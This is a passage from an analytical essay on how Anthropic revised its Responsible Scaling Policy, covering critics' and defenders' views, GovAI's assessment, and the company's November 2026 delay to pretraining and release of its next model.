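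### Was the promise ever binding?

Critics of version 3.0 argue that a promise matters only when the person who made it would rather not keep it. Anthropic did not need a policy to add safeguards that were cheap or good for business, they say. The policy was supposed to make a difference when safety required a painful choice, but the company changed it as that moment approached. On this view, the earlier versions only described what Anthropic expected to want and were never commitments.

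The damage would then include decisions that other people made because they believed the promise. Some researchers say they chose jobs partly on that basis, and one critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if the company could not put protections in place fast enough. He also warned that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

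Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a question of trust, and notes that Karnofsky, the rewrite's leading advocate, was not at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One of Mowshowitz's readers on LessWrong asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

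Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people easily got the impression of an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He says such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main purpose.

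Karnofsky argues against rigid promises, regardless of what anyone intended in 2023, because companies may predict the future badly. A firm commitment can stop a company from doing the wrong thing later if its predictions were correct, but it stops the company from doing the right thing if they were wrong. Safety staff then spend their time complying with an outdated rule, colleagues satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and people start to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky says he wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, but doesn't want every policy to be hard to change for any reason.

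Karnofsky gives some evidence that this had begun to happen. The ASL-3 security work concentrated on protecting model weights and limiting outgoing data, and he worries that Anthropic neglected routine improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. The problem was worse at the next levels, which staff generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models might reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Because the goal seemed out of reach, it did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had.

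Anthropic adds that the evidence about risk was too unclear to persuade anyone else to slow down. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A company that paused in these conditions might have seemed to be raising a false alarm.

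Anthropic's solution was to set ambitious but achievable public goals. There is a little evidence that this works. By April 2026 it had launched some research projects and written an internal report on data retention, two modest goals from its first roadmap. In October it completed an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, which was more impressive because it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it could reach that goal. But Anthropic graded that result itself, and none of the three goals required it to hold back a product.

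Karnofsky is right that some of the old commitments were badly designed, and a policy nobody can follow offers little protection. But his argument supports replacing a bad rule with a better one of similar strength. For example, Anthropic could have dropped the requirement to resist state attackers while promising to delay any model whose risks its own experts judged unacceptable. Instead, it left that decision almost entirely to its executives. This may have been the company's best choice in a competitive market, but it gives outsiders much less to rely on.

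The old policy did constrain Anthropic to some extent, although cynics say it was never binding. The company spent a good deal of money and effort on the ASL-3 filters, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. Anthropic accepted the expense and the complaints, but would not accept the risk of a pause lasting years. This record suggests that the company would follow the policy only until the burden became too great, a weaker commitment than many supporters believed it had made in 2023.

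In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, which closely resembles the highest research threshold in version 2.2. If the old policy had still applied, the company might have faced a long pause within nine months of the rewrite. Karnofsky would call this a reason the change was necessary, while critics would say the old promise was meant for this situation. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about whether a single company should stop when its rivals will not.

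### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more information. They preferred the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

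Williams and Freund still expect some harm from dropping the promise to pause. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return. Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the pause than some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also argue that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should press harder for binding regulation.

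This verdict is sensible, but the temptation they saw in the second option remains in the third. Version 3.4 still allows the marginal-risk argument. Requiring votes from the board and the trust is a real improvement, but it does not make the argument less convenient.

Anthropic could also require a six-month wait before any change that weakens a safeguard takes effect, unless the trust agrees to an earlier date. The company could still correct a mistake quickly by persuading the trustees, who own no shares in it, but it could no longer lower a standard on its own a week before having to meet it. The delay would probably have stopped the May 2025 amendment from applying to Claude Opus 4. It would not have prevented version 3.0, but critics would have had six months to argue with the company while the old promise was still in force.

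### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei disclosed several acts of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports often merged them into one pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the essay in which the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data.

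| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
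| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on how fast AI can improve itself |

Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may set the company back more than the delay, which ends after some weeks, because the researchers who change teams are no longer available to make the next model more capable.

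The announcement reveals little about who made these decisions. Amodei writes that "we" recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, but does not mention the RSP, the board or the trust in that passage. Nobody has publicly reported that the directors or trustees asked for a delay or voted on one. They may have been consulted, and Kaplan presumably took part, since the officer and the chief executive approve development plans together.

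The RSP probably did not require the training delay. Amodei did not cite either of the competitive conditions under which the policy commits Anthropic to a delay. One of them requires a clear lead, but he described a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also lets the company pause whenever it likes, and the company seems to have done so here. Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards following the laws he proposes, and hopes to "formalize" them over time, but Anthropic had not added them to the RSP by 2 December.

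The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to hold a model back, but almost no evidence that the formal arrangements made them do it. It resembles the delay of the first Claude more than the automatic pause in version 1.0. Karnofsky could fairly point out that a flexible policy did not prevent restraint. But the leaders who chose this delay can also end it, and Amodei's condition for extending it is that "we are not satisfied" with progress by January. That condition does not define the higher standard, which a director would need to know to hold the company to it.

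The same weakness affects the largest promise in the essay. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise applies only if Anthropic's leaders conclude that they can't build AI safely, and that conclusion would cost the company more money than any it has reached before.

The amount of progress Anthropic will lose to the delay is also uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and if Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks would be about half that lead. If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimated, six weeks would contain about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. But only pretraining of the next model stopped. Anthropic could still improve its existing models and plan the next one, so it will lose far less than all of that progress.

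According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day of the news. This does not prove that restraint is good for business, because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had circulated over the weekend and may have attracted buyers. Since the share price rose, the delay has not yet shown what Anthropic would do if safety lowered it.

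A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another noted that the six weeks would end around when the new US Congress takes office. Others replied that the company had taken further costly steps, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The doubt about the training schedule is reasonable, because Anthropic gives up little by delaying if it would not have started the work in November anyway.

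Critics also compared Amodei's proposals with his company's conduct. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei suggests the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one, so Anthropic's wait is at most a quarter of that. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of press coverage, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called even the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation.

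Amodei hopes that Anthropic will lead a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices because employees and customers want them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to this strategy as a whole. He replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but not always.

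Outsiders can find out whether the delay is real without knowing Amodei's motives. METR already has a team with employee-like access, and Anthropic could ask it to confirm from training plans and computing records that the model was due to start in November and did not. Anthropic could also publish the security and alignment standard before January and have the board decide whether the company has met it. The directors would then be checking a specific promise with a date, much as they were meant to under version 1.0.
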